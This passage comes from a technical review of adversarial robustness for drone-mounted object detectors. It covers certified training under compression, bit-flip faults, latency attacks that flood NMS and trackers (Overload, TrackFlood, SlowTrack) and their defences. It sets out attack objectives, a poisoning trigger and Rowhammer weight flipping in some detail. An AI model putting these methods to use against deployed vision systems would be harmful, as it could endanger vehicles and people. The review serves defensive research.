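L_clean is the ordinary loss, and L_cert estimates the loss under the worst allowed pixel changes. For pruning, C contains the full network and a version with a randomly chosen share of its weights removed. For quantization, the software searches for the most harmful small shift to the weights and trains against it. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a quantization step, so if the allowed shift is at least that large, the worst shift is at least as harmful as rounding. This is guaranteed only for the exact worst shift, which training approximates.

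The table shows results for a seven-layer classifier on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, which is the share of images for which a verifier proved that the answer stays correct under any perturbation of up to 8/255.

| Tested as | Trained for pruning | Trained for quantization | Trained for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 52.0 / 34.8 | 51.3 / 32.7 | 50.1 / 31.9 |
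| 70% pruned | 51.9 / 32.5 | 45.6 / 27.9 | 48.6 / 31.2 |
| INT8 | 38.2 / 21.6 | 49.2 / 28.8 | 42.6 / 27.5 |

Training a network for one kind of compression did not prepare it well for the other. The network trained for pruning lost 13 points of certified accuracy when quantized to INT8. Training for both gave a reasonable compromise, but Xu and Singh tested that network either pruned or quantized and report no result with both applied, which is the case a drone developer would care about.

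The comparison with ordinary certified training also needs checking, because a fault in converting the ordinary method's model seems more likely than extreme sensitivity to rounding. That model lost 7 points of clean accuracy at FP16, where rounding changes a typical number by less than one part in 2,000. Karimov and colleagues' detectors lost almost nothing at FP16. At INT8, the ordinary method's certified accuracy fell from 35.1 to 1.1 percent, which makes CACTUS look very strong by comparison. CACTUS training took 416 minutes for pruning and 365 for quantization on an A100, a data-centre chip, compared with 296 for the ordinary method.

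### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate proves that, for one image x with true class y, the right class stays ahead under every allowed change:

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\big[f_y(x+\delta)-f_k(x+\delta)\big] > 0 \quad \text{for every } k \ne y.$$

The simplest way to verify that no attack within the budget can succeed is to start with a range for each pixel and compute the range that every later value could take. The image is certified if the lowest possible score for the right class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class. These ranges are often too wide, so the verifier may fail to certify a safe image. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robustness, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

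The guarantee covers only the images the verifier checked and only changes within ε, so it does not extend to printed patches. It also applies only to the exact network the verifier analysed, so a certificate for the FP32 version does not automatically hold for the INT8 engine on the drone.

Xu and Singh tested only classifiers. Extending their proof to detectors would require showing that a box of the right class stays above the confidence threshold, overlaps the object closely enough and survives non-maximum suppression (NMS). Researchers have instead certified detectors with randomized smoothing, which combines the predictions for many noisy copies of an image. Running the network that many times would take longer than the 33 milliseconds available for each frame. Certified training adds no computation in flight, but at a perturbation size of 8/255 it still leaves about two thirds of small,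 centred CIFAR-10 images without a guarantee.

### Bit errors and low voltage

An adversarially trained, compressed network can still fail if memory errors on the drone change its weights. A chip's energy use rises roughly with the square of its voltage, so halving the voltage cuts energy use to about a quarter. But memory cells differ slightly, and at low voltage the weakest stop holding their bits reliably. The locations of these faulty cells stay the same on a given chip but differ between chips.

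An attacker can also flip bits deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a malicious program accesses rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. The program has to run on the drone's computer, so the attacker needs the same kind of access as for altering the camera frames digitally.

The number format affects how much damage one bit flip can do. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as the INT8 integer 50, with a scale of 0.01, flipping the top bit changes the integer to −78 and the weight to −0.78. In FP32, flipping the top exponent bit changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Quantization therefore limits the harm from the worst single flip, though many flips that each cause a smaller change can still break the network.

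Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *FortiSky*, trained drone navigation networks to tolerate both kinds of bit error. They call the deliberate kind adversarial, but these are changes to stored weights, so the work does not test altered images or patches. The main network takes up 1.1 MB and chooses among 25 flight actions. Training has two stages:

1. Before deployment, the software finds the bit flips that do the most damage, at most one per weight. It updates the network using gradients from both the intact and the corrupted weights.
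2. On the drone, the network continues learning at low voltage, so that it adapts to the faulty cells of that particular chip.

The table gives the percentage of simulated flights that reached their destination in a group of drones. Vmin is the chip's lowest rated voltage.

| Training | 60 deliberate flips | 0.74 Vmin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2 | 67.6 | 9.8 |
| Deliberate flips only | 90.0 | 69.2 | 67.0 |
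| Low-voltage errors only | 62.4 | 90.4 | 60.2 |
| Both, before deployment | 79.8 | 89.2 | 77.8 |
| FortiSky's two stages | 90.0 | 90.2 | 88.2 |

Training on low-voltage errors raised success under deliberate flips from 15.2 to 62.4 percent, but training on deliberate flips barely helped at low voltage. Wan and colleagues' conclusion that training on one kind of error does little for the other is therefore true in only one direction. FortiSky's lead over training on both kinds of error before deployment may come more from learning on the actual chip than from the order of the stages.

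Wan and colleagues estimate that the processor used 3.73 times less energy at 0.74 Vmin than at 1 volt. The energy for a whole flight fell by 14.6 percent, from 75.8 to 64.7 joules, partly because a cooler processor doesn't need a heavy heat sink. These figures combine published measurements of memory chips with simulated flights of a DJI Tello, an 80-gram drone. Jetson boards stay within their rated voltage in their normal power modes, so a developer can't assume the same saving. Corrupting some weights during a detector's adversarial training could take little extra effort, but it would need its own tests.

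### A pruned drone detector trained on 200 frames

In *YOLO-SAT*, Sa'ad and Adebayo (2025) reduced YOLOv12n from 2.56 to 2.17 million parameters and used a kind of adversarial training to teach it to find waste in the desert from a drone. In the self-adversarial step, the software alters each batch of images to make the objects harder to detect, then trains the network on the altered images. The "pruning" seems to have been mainly a configuration change that builds a shallower network, so the paper provides little evidence about removing filters from a trained one.

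The paper does not test the detector against any attack. On clean images, adding the self-adversarial step changed mAP50 from 94.2 to 94.1 and the stricter mAP50-95 from 77.3 to 77.8. Latency fell from 17.3 to 16.3 milliseconds, but the self-adversarial step does not change the detector's layers, so the difference is probably measurement noise. The only hardware the paper names is an RTX A4500, a workstation graphics card.

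The data are the larger problem. All 2,129 labelled images, including the 426 in the test set, come from 200 drone frames, expanded by cropping, mixing and other changes. If Sa'ad and Adebayo split the collection after expanding it, nearly every test image had a variant of the same frame in the training set. If they split it first, the test still covers only about 40 original frames. Either way, a score of 94 shows that the detector works well on these scenes, but it might do much worse over another stretch of desert. Robustness tests on other small aerial datasets can have the same weakness.

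A better test set would come from flights and places not in the training set. The developer should split the original frames by flight before making altered copies, and also keep the test frames out of the calibration images.

### One build, measured step by step

*DUST-YOLO* (2026) describes a complete system for a Jetson Orin NX, although its detector derives from the much larger YOLOv5l. Pruning and repeated retraining reduced the detector from 45.5 to 23.7 million parameters. QAT then converted most convolutions to INT8 and kept the attention layers at FP16. Inference time fell from 62.7 to 18.9 milliseconds, with an mAP50 of 43.7 on the VisDrone aerial dataset. The whole system, which also decodes and prepares the video, took 36.3 milliseconds per frame, slightly too slow for 30 frames per second.

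The pruned FP32 network scored 45.1, higher than the original, and the build succeeded at every step when judged by clean accuracy. However, it was not tested against attacks, and repeated retraining on ordinary images erased robustness in Thorsteinsson and colleagues' classifiers. A developer who hardened such a network first could lose most of the benefit, and these measurements would not show the loss.

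This example is hypothetical, and all the scores in its table are invented. A developer wants to run YOLO26n on a Jetson Orin Nano to detect vehicles. The test set has 500 aerial images from places that are not in the training data. The attack is 50-step PGD at 4/255, and the developer regenerates it for each new version of the model except where noted in the table.

| Version of the detector | Clean mAP50 | Attacked mAP50 |
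|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardened, FP32 | 55 | 30 |
| 2. 30% of filters removed | 38 | 14 |
| 3a. Version 2 retrained on clean images | 56 | 4 |
| 3b. Version 2 retrained on attacked images | 53 | 27 |
| 4a. Version 3b in simulated INT8, new attack | 52 | 33 |
| 4b. The same, with the attack made for 3b | 52 | 26 |
| 5. TensorRT engine on the Jetson, images from 4b | 49 | 21 |

The measurement right after pruning shows how much performance pruning itself removed. Without it, the developer could not tell whether a poor final result came from a bad choice of filters or from bad retraining. After retraining, version 3a has the higher clean accuracy, so the developer needs the score under attack to see that 3b is the better version to keep.

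After quantization, robustness appears to rise from 27 to 33. Under the attack carried over from version 3b it is only 26, so the apparent gain comes from gradient masking, and the developer should record 26. If the developer uses quantization-aware training (QAT) instead of post-training quantization (PTQ), that training must also include attacked images, or it could repeat the mistake in 3a.

The last row points to a fault in the export, because the same images now score lower than in the simulation. The developer can compare the outputs layer by layer, check which layers run at INT8, and make sure that the image resizing matches. With TensorRT 10.3.0, the developer can also check which of YOLO26's detection heads is running. Exporting the same network at FP16 would help isolate the cause, and FP16 may be the better final choice. Pruning a network this small is hard to justify unless the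 time it saves on the board is needed.

PGD doesn't test adversarial patches, the most likely attack in the field, so versions 1, 3b and 5 also need a patch test. The developer should optimize one patch against version 1 and another against 3b, then count how many patched vehicles each version misses at the confidence threshold used in flight. If 3b resists the patch optimized against version 1 but not the one optimized against 3b, pruning has only made the first patch ineffective, and the detector is still vulnerable to new ones. In a final run on the Jetson, the developer should record the time per frame and the number of boxes above the threshold, with and without the attacks, because a detector can stay accurate but take too long to process each frame.

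## Attacks that slow the detector down

A detector can also fail by giving the right answer too late. Its network does the same amount of arithmetic for every image, so an attacker has to target a later step whose work depends on what the image contains. In most detectors that step is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicate boxes and takes longer when there are more boxes to check. Newer detectors can run without NMS, but the tracker that processes their output also slows down when it receives more boxes.

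### Why extra boxes slow NMS

To find the duplicates, NMS sorts the boxes above the confidence threshold, computes the overlap of every pair, and then goes down the sorted list deleting boxes. The time for sorting grows only slightly faster than the number of boxes, so most of the cost comes from the comparisons and deletions. With n boxes above the threshold, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

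so doubling the boxes roughly quadruples the work. An ordinary photograph might leave 28 boxes, which make 378 pairs. An attack that leaves 24,000 boxes makes about 288 million.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, timed NMS on a Jetson NX using artificial boxes. For small counts, fixed costs dominate and the time stays flat. Above some count N it follows the square:

$$T_{\text{NMS}} \approx \begin{cases} T_{\text{base}} & \text{if } n \le N,\\ \alpha n^2 & \text{if } n > N. \end{cases}$$

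The number of boxes affects the running time of non-maximum suppression (NMS) much more than whether they overlap. NMS took about twice as long when every box survived as when all the boxes were identical, while adding more boxes raised the time up to 20-fold. Earlier attacks shrank the boxes so that more would survive, which uses a lot of memory and gains the attacker little.

The network's design limits how many boxes an attacker can create. YOLOv5 predicts three boxes per grid cell, or 25,200 for a 640-pixel image. YOLOv8 and YOLO26 predict one per cell, or 8,400, so they can produce only about a ninth as many pairs of boxes.

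### Overload on a Jetson NX

Overload alters an image so that as many predictions as possible pass the confidence threshold. It maximizes

$$\sum_i F\big(c_i(x)\big),$$

where c_i is the confidence of the i-th prediction and F is a function that rises steeply at first and then flattens, such as a logarithm. The flattening matters because a box only has to pass the threshold, and raising its confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 gives NMS no extra work. With a logarithm, the basic attack put 22,273 boxes into NMS on the median image for YOLOv5s. With squared confidence, which rewards boxes that are already confident, it managed only 6,934. Overload also divides the image into a grid and shifts its effort towards cells where it can still add boxes.

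Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 COCO photographs and ran two compact detectors through TensorRT on the Jetson NX. The table shows the image with the median processing time in each case.

| Detector | Image | Boxes entering NMS | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | Clean | 28 | 16.4 ms |
| YOLOv5s | Attacked | 24,000 | 217.8 ms |
| YOLOv5n | Clean | 22 | 11.5 ms |
| YOLOv5n | Attacked | 22,363 | 128.9 ms |

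The attack made YOLOv5s about 13 times slower and YOLOv5n about 11 times slower. At 30 frames per second, YOLOv5s spends six and a half frame intervals on one attacked image, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels more than 4 metres in that time. Attacking only one image in four in a stream still cut the average rate for YOLOv5s from 43.5 to 12.3 frames per second.

These attacks slow edge hardware the most. When every image was attacked, the time per image rose from 16 to 54 milliseconds on an A100 data-centre chip and from 23 to 230 milliseconds on the Jetson.

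The square law is only approximate, though. One attacked image with 20,923 boxes took YOLOv5n 208.3 milliseconds, longer than the image with 22,363 boxes in the table. For YOLOv5s, the paper gives a median time of 167.4 milliseconds in one table and 209.6 in another, for what appears to be the same set of attacked images. This variation is too small to explain a tenfold slowdown, but it could explain a 20 percent difference between two attacks.

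Overload needs full access to the detector's neural network and works on one image at a time. Altering 16 images on a V100, a data-centre chip, took about three minutes, or 11 seconds per image, so an attacker can't compute a new change for each live frame. To attack a flying drone, they would need one fixed pattern that works on frames they haven't seen.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues had already made such a universal perturbation to overload NMS in *Phantom Sponges* (2023), but it needs a larger change to the image. The usual measure of this change is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Chen and colleagues list about 19,000 boxes for Phantom Sponges at a norm of 70 and 20,000 for Overload at a norm of 15. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these norms correspond to typical pixel changes of about 16/255 and 3.5/255 on a 640-pixel image.

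### Training a detector to stay within its time limit

*Can't Slow me Down* describes Underload, a form of adversarial training (AT) that tries to keep the number of boxes under attack low enough for a given device. It models NMS time as

$$T_{\text{NMS}} = \frac{\alpha n^2}{S} + \frac{\beta n}{B}.$$

S is the speed at which the GPU computes overlaps, B is the bandwidth between the GPU and the CPU that deletes the boxes, and α and β are fitted constants. On a Jetson, the GPU and CPU share memory, so the second term represents whatever time the transfer still takes.

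Let R be the time left in the frame budget after the network has run. NMS finishes in time as long as n stays below the positive root of

$$\frac{\alpha}{S}n^2 + \frac{\beta}{B}n - R = 0,$$

which is

$$n_{\max} = \frac{S}{2\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2}{B^2}+\frac{4\alpha R}{S}}-\frac{\beta}{B}\right).$$

The preprint gives a different limit, which omits the final β/B and has a minus sign under the root where there should be a plus. In that version, the limit falls as the spare time grows, and with enough spare time the root becomes imaginary. This may be only a mistake in the write-up, but anyone who reimplements the method should use the corrected form.

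Overload's measurements give a rough idea of the limit's size. On the Jetson NX, 24,000 boxes added about 201 milliseconds to YOLOv5s. Ignoring the linear term, α/S is then about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ milliseconds. At 30 frames per second YOLOv5s has 16.9 milliseconds to spare, so

$$n_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{16.9}{3.5\times10^{-7}}} \approx 7{,}000.$$

A defence therefore doesn't have to stop every false box. It has to keep the total under a few thousand.

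Underload's training attack raises the objectness loss because latency attacks produce confident boxes on empty background. It leaves a rectangle over each labelled object unaltered, which concentrates the training on the background, where false boxes appear first. A larger rectangle preserves more clean accuracy but lets more boxes through under attack. The software trains for some epochs, counts the boxes, and resizes the rectangle, repeating these steps until the count is close to the limit. The paper's text describes shrinking the rectangle, while its printed algorithm enlarges it, but both aim for a count close to the limit. The limit applies to the average count, so individual frames can still exceed it.

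The table gives mAP50 before and after this training. BDD is a set of road scenes with many small vehicles and pedestrians.

| Detector | Dataset | Clean | Under Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | VOC | 55.8 → 48.5 | 5.2 → 33.3 |
| YOLOv5s | VOC | 73.3 → 68.9 | 4.5 → 53.3 |
| YOLOv8s | VOC | 82.5 → 72.6 | 7.7 → 66.5 |
| YOLOv5s | COCO | 51.3 → 43.6 | 7.9 → 36.7 |
| YOLOv5s | BDD | 50.7 → 34.6 | 4.7 → 26.5 |

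YOLOv5s on VOC is the best case, with a loss of only 4.4 points on clean images. The same detector lost 16 points on BDD, and drone images are probably more like BDD's than VOC's. Underload's advantage over older methods also depends on the data. Under the Overload attack, it beat MTD, the multi-task training described earlier, by 3.9 points on VOC but only 0.2 points on COCO.

The effect on speed is clearer. The paper's main result is a recovery from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX, or from about 77 to 23 milliseconds per frame. It also gives times in milliseconds for networks that run through TensorRT:

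| Detector | Board | Clean | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, Underload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | Orin NX | 19.2 | 87.7 | 19.9 |
| YOLOv5s | Xavier NX | 30.8 | 418.5 | 31.0 |
| YOLOv8s | Orin NX | 18.2 | 21.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv8s | Xavier NX | 42.2 | 45.7 | 40.3 |

Underload returned every processing time under attack to about its clean level without adding any work in flight. But the attack had added only 3.5 milliseconds to YOLOv8s. That is less than the model's smaller number of predictions would suggest, so the attack may have produced fewer boxes than the model allows. YOLO26 makes the same number of predictions as YOLOv8, so the attack may slow it by a similar amount if it uses NMS. YOLO26s had 4.3 milliseconds to spare in the 5-watt test described earlier, and a board running at that power would probably take longer to process the same boxes.

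One reason for caution is that training changed each pixel value by at most 1/255. On a 640-pixel image, such a change has an L2 norm of at most about 4.3, while the test attacks went up to 70. At a norm of 30, hardened YOLOv5s still scored 68.4, compared with 51.2 for the ordinary version. Robustness to changes so much larger than those in training is unusual and may mean that the test attack was weak. Chen and colleagues reported almost no remaining accuracy at a norm of 15, yet the ordinary YOLOv5s in these tests still scored 66.1 at a norm of 20. Different models, images or pixel scales could explain the gap, but the method needs testing against a stronger attack aimed at the hardened network.

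### Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) doubt that attacks on non-maximum suppression (NMS) slow detectors down. They tested published attacks with their evaluation framework, EVADE, and concluded that in their current form the attacks are "just fantasy". According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the tests covered four attacks, including Overload and Phantom Sponges, on seven hardware platforms and 15 YOLO models, with three export formats and three datasets.

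The attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version. Chen and colleagues had also found no transfer within the YOLOv5 family, although they could build one image that worked on several models when they had access to all of them. The universal perturbations also failed when the dataset changed, even from one set of driving images to another.

The attacks' poor transfer between networks gives little protection once an attacker has recovered the drone's own network, but it makes retraining more useful. Converting the network cannot replace retraining, because the attacks transferred between export formats, and Overload also transferred to INT8 models.

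Whether an attack slows a detector too much depends on the time budget. Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes against budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a GPU, no YOLO model could produce enough boxes to exceed these budgets. On a CPU, NMS could take 2 seconds for YOLOv5 but stayed under 500 milliseconds for YOLOv8. A drone working at 30 frames per second has only 33.3 milliseconds in total for each frame, so an attack that stays within the budgets in this study could still make the drone miss a frame.

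Even so, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the 201 milliseconds that Overload added on the Jetson NX. Gu and colleagues point out that the original attack papers left out settings that strongly affect the result, such as the confidence threshold and the NMS software. An attacker needs far less effort to push a box into NMS at a benchmark threshold of 0.001 than at 0.25. The safest reading is that large slowdowns do occur with some older detectors and settings, and that developers have to measure the delay on their own board.

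Delivery is another obstacle, since most of the attacks in EVADE change pixels digitally and need write access to the camera frame. The exception is Daedalus, which also worked from printed posters, although it was designed mainly to produce false boxes, not delay. The survey covers other routes, such as SlowPerception, a 2024 attack that projects a pattern of light into the scene and caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds in a driving system. A projector is much less practical against a drone in daylight, because the drone's camera captures the pattern from far away and only for a moment.

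An attacker could also plant the weakness in the network. One attack poisons the training images so that a chosen trigger makes NMS run longer, without changing accuracy on clean images. If the trigger works when printed, the attacker does not need access to the camera frame. Another attack uses Rowhammer, the memory attack described earlier, to flip 31 bits of a detector's weights, which slowed the detector by as much as 71.6 milliseconds per image.

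### Limiting the boxes before and after NMS

The simplest defence is to limit the number of boxes, but its effectiveness depends on where the limit applies. Ultralytics' NMS software sorts the boxes that pass the confidence threshold, keeps at most 30,000 of them, runs NMS, and then keeps at most 300 of the remaining boxes.

The second limit does not speed up NMS, because it applies only after NMS has compared all the pairs. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered it from 300 to 10 as one of their defences, and the number of final boxes under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. As Gu and colleagues note, the final count could not have exceeded 10 whatever happened inside NMS, so this result does not show whether the defence saved any time. The lower limit does protect the tracker, which then receives at most 10 boxes per frame.

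To protect NMS itself, a developer has to lower the first limit. Its default of 30,000 is higher than the number of boxes that YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can predict, so it never takes effect. A limit of 1,000 would leave about 500,000 pairs of boxes, compared with 288 million for 24,000 boxes, and NMS would take about as long as on a clean image. The images in Chen and colleagues' timing table had at most 234 boxes before the attack, so a limit of 1,000 would rarely affect ordinary photographs. An aerial view of a full car park could need more, so the developer should base the limit on the busiest scenes the drone is likely to fly over.

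Such a limit guarantees the timing but not the detections. NMS keeps the most confident boxes, so if the attack makes its false boxes more confident than the real ones, the limit will discard the real ones. Underload's training is meant to prevent the false boxes from appearing, and the limit bounds the delay even when that training fails, so the two defences work well together.

### Detectors without NMS

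Removing NMS makes the detector's own running time almost constant. *Can't Slow me Down* timed DETR and RT-DETR, two detectors that need no NMS, on images with up to 100 objects and found little change. The test used ordinary objects arranged in a grid rather than an attack, but a network that always outputs the same number of predictions has no obvious step for an attacker to overload.

An attack can still slow the tracker. For each frame, a typical tracker predicts where its existing tracks should be, compares these predictions with the new boxes, and finds the best matching. With T tracks and D boxes, it fills a table of T × D entries, and in the worst case the matching time grows with the cube of the larger number. Boxes that match nothing can start new tracks, which make the table larger in the next frame.

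Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked this step in September 2026. Their attack looks for pixel changes that maximize

$$\sum_i w_i + \lambda\big[\text{Var}_w(b_x)+\text{Var}_w(b_y)\big], \qquad w_i = \sigma\big(50\,(c_i-0.25)\big).$$

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so w_i is close to 1 when a prediction's confidence c_i is above the threshold of 0.25 and close to 0 when it is below. The first term therefore approximately counts the boxes above the threshold. The second term measures how far apart their centres (b_x, b_y) are, because scattered boxes create many tracks, while nearby boxes may merge into one. For RT-DETR, which makes only 300 predictions, the attack instead tries to raise each prediction's confidence above the threshold separately.

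The researchers used KITTI road scenes to make one universal perturbation for each detector and budget. They then timed the detector and tracker on 593 other frames, using a Jetson AGX Orin, the largest module in its series. Each cell in the table shows how many times longer the two took together under attack, followed by the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline. ByteTrack and OC-SORT are common trackers.

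| Detector | Tracker | 8/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10n | ByteTrack | 1.47×, 0% | 6.90×, 62% |
| YOLOv10n | OC-SORT | 2.11×, 0% | 13.54×, 100% |
| YOLO26n | ByteTrack | 1.18×, 0% | 3.10×, 0% |
| YOLO26n | OC-SORT | 1.37×, 0% | 5.09×, 72% |
| RT-DETR-l | ByteTrack | 1.09×, 0% | 1.90×, 26% |
| RT-DETR-l | OC-SORT | 1.11×, 0% | 2.19×, 78% |

The detectors' own running time changed by no more than 1 percent in these tests, so nearly all of the delay came from the tracker. At a budget of 8/255, the slowdown with ByteTrack was 1.09 to 1.47 times, and no frame was late. The severe delays came at 32/255, where the changes to the image are large enough for a person to notice. At that budget, the delays were smaller with YOLO26n than with YOLOv10n because the attack could create only 98 detections per frame on YOLO26n, compared with 238 on YOLOv10n.

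The 593 frames came from what appears to be a random split of pooled video frames, so some may have been near copies of training frames. The researchers also tested four complete sequences kept out of training. On these, at 8/255, ByteTrack slowed by an average factor of 1.05 to 1.29, so the attack had only a small effect on new scenes.

With perturbations of up to 8/255, the time OC-SORT took to track YOLOv10n's detections rose from 3.8 to 11.1 milliseconds per frame. The AGX Orin could absorb the extra 7.3 milliseconds, but they would not fit into the 4.3 milliseconds that YOLO26s has to spare on a smaller board at 5 watts. If the drone runs the detector on its GPU and the tracker on its CPU at the same time, however, a slower tracker lowers the frame rate only once it takes longer than the detector.

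Drone cameras move constantly, so drone trackers often have to estimate the camera's motion before matching, which leaves less time to meet the deadline. The KITTI results show only part of this problem. BoT-SORT's motion estimate took 12 to 21 milliseconds per frame, regardless of the number of boxes. With YOLOv10n, BoT-SORT already missed 7 percent of deadlines at 4/255, where the attack had almost no effect on speed. At 8/255 it missed 12 percent, although the slowdown was only 1.14 times. Even a small slowdown can make a system miss frames if it is already close to its deadline.

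TrackFlood's defence limits how many boxes the detector passes to the tracker. With YOLO26n and ByteTrack, a limit of 10 reduced the slowdown from 1.17 to 1.10 times and kept 95 percent of the boxes on clean images. A limit of 5 reduced it to 1.03 times but kept only 67 percent. The paper doesn't measure how many of the lost boxes were real objects. Limits this low suit a road with six detections per frame much better than an aerial view with dozens of vehicles.

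### False tracks that build up over time

Limiting the boxes in each frame does not limit the number of tracks. If a tracker keeps each lost track for R frames and receives up to D boxes in each frame, the number of tracks can approach

$$M = R \times D.$$

At 500 new boxes per frame, 30 frames produce 15,000 tracks, which the tracker has to compare with another 500 boxes in every frame. SlowTrack, an attack from 2024, exploits this by creating false tracks and causing them to be detected again before they expire. According to the survey, it slowed the tracking stage by an average of 454 times and the whole camera system by 28 times. In a driving simulator, 95 percent of the attacked cars crashed, compared with about 30 percent under earlier attacks.

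Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, proposed a defence against it in October 2026. The same group wrote *TrackFlood* and the survey, so much of the recent evidence on trackers comes from one laboratory. TrackShield works inside the tracker and needs no retraining:

- It watches six counts and ratios, such as the number of tracks and the share of boxes that find a match, and compares them with their normal levels.
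- When the counts look abnormal, it allows at most 15 new tracks per frame.
- When they stay abnormal, it deletes tracks that have at least two of three warning signs: they are young, have few matches, or have low confidence.
- At all times, it limits the number of tracks and boxes that enter each of the tracker's three rounds of matching.

The last measure guarantees a limit on the number of comparisons made during matching. In the main test, the three rounds could compare at most 24 × 20, 4 × 19 and 2 × 4 pairs of tracks and boxes, a total of 564 per frame, however many boxes the attacker created. But sorting the tracks and predicting their positions still take longer when there are more tracks.

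The test ran YOLOX-S and ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, using street videos of pedestrians. The last column gives the 99th-percentile time the whole system took to process a frame.

| Condition | Average tracks | Tracking time | 99% of frames within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms |
| Clean, TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 42.4 ms |
| SlowTrack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms |
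| SlowTrack, matching limits only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms |
| SlowTrack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms |

TrackShield removed nearly all of the delay and added about 1 millisecond per frame. The matching limits accounted for most of the reduction, but on their own they left 80 percent of frames past the 50-millisecond deadline, compared with 0.7 percent for the full defence. The researchers used 50 milliseconds because the system was too slow for a 33-millisecond deadline even without an attack. Across six videos, the full defence cut tracking time under attack by a factor of 23 to 27. On a seventh, which showed a crowded scene, the attack had little effect.

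On clean video, the defence lowered the tracker's accuracy slightly, from 57.6 to 56.5 on MOTA, the usual score, which subtracts missed objects, false detections and mixed-up identities from a perfect 100. The threshold for what counts as abnormal needs careful tuning, because a slightly more sensitive setting lowered MOTA to 17.4. At that setting, the defence was active on almost every clean frame and kept deleting the tracks of people who had just appeared.

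Under attack, TrackShield keeps the system on time, but the defended tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 labelled objects. Without the defence it missed 8,263 and reported 189,508 false ones, so neither result would be useful for guidance. Gu and colleagues argue that a system which responds on time, even with poor output, gives other software a chance to detect the problem and switch to a fallback. For a drone, the fallback could be climbing, turning back or ignoring the camera. A drone without one gains little from receiving empty results on time.

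The defence could help an attacker hide an object, because TrackShield deletes every new track, including those of real objects, while the counts stay abnormal. An attacker might create just enough false boxes to keep the counts abnormal, and a vehicle that came into view would then never get a track. Gu and colleagues did not test attacks designed around the defence. They tried exempting new tracks from deletion in their first frame, which prevented the collapse on clean video at the sensitive setting, but the tracker still missed more than 95 percent of objects under attack.

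The researchers also set the limits using clean frames from the same video they then tested. A drone flying from open country to a town would encounter many more objects than its limits allow, so a developer should base the limits on the most crowded flights, although this raises the worst-case time.

TrackShield doesn't reduce the work done before matching. Some trackers run a second network on every box to recognize the object's appearance. With a version of BoT-SORT that does this, SlowTrack raised the tracking time to 26.7 seconds per frame, and TrackShield reduced it only to 10.9 seconds because the appearance network still processed every box. TrackFlood's limit on the number of boxes passed from the detector to the tracker would have bounded that step too. A drone with such a tracker therefore needs both limits, and a third before NMS if its detector uses NMS.

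## What onboard defences cost in frame rate

Limits on boxes and tracks take little time because they reduce computation. Most other defences that run in flight add computation to every frame. On the 5-watt set-up described at the start, YOLO26s leaves 4.3 milliseconds of each 33.3-millisecond frame for these defences, and YOLO26n leaves 15.7. Few published defences are fast enough to run in either amount of time.

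Adversarial training (AT) adds no such work, though speed can still differ slightly. Canady, Zhou and colleagues found in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems* that hardened YOLOv3 models ran a little slower than ordinary ones, probably because they detected more boxes in attacked images.

### Filters that clean every frame

A filter changes the image before it reaches the detector. For example, JPEG compression removes fine detail, and local gradient smoothing (LGS) dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they usually do in a printed pattern.

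*AdROD*, the August 2026 driving paper whose own defence comes later in this section, compared both filters using YOLO-small on 640-pixel images. It reports each slowdown as a multiple of the undefended detector's time per image, which is about 14 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Xavier. The conversions to milliseconds here assume the multiples hold on that board.

With LGS, processing took 1.1 times as long, adding about 1.4 milliseconds. That would fit the budget, but LGS also smooths the edges of real objects, and it lowered clean accuracy from 56.2 to 47.2 mAP50. With JPEG compression, processing took 6.7 times as long, or about 95 milliseconds in total. Jetson modules have dedicated JPEG hardware, so an implementation that used it would probably be much faster, but there is little reason to build one because compression barely reduced the success of patches.

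Purification filters the image with a diffusion model, which adds enough noise to mask the attacker's changes, then removes the noise step by step until a clean-looking image remains. Each denoising step requires a full run of a neural network, and the standard method can take up to 1,000 steps.

GuardAI, an EU project on secure edge AI, has tried to make this fast enough for drones. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes the project's purifier, VisionGuard, which takes larger jumps and needs as few as 30 steps. A distilled version also uses a smaller network. The table gives the time per image on a Jetson Xavier NX.

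| Purifier | CIFAR-10 (32-pixel images) | CelebA-HQ (high-resolution faces) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion | 4.70 s | 214.4 s |
| VisionGuard | 0.216 s | 7.57 s |
| Distilled VisionGuard | 0.137 s | 3.15 s |

Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)*, describe the speed-up as "up to 60×". The table roughly supports that for large images, but for small ones the speed-up is about 34 times. Even the fastest version needs four frame budgets to clean a 32-pixel image before the detector can start. In the time it takes to clean a high-resolution image, a drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 47 metres.

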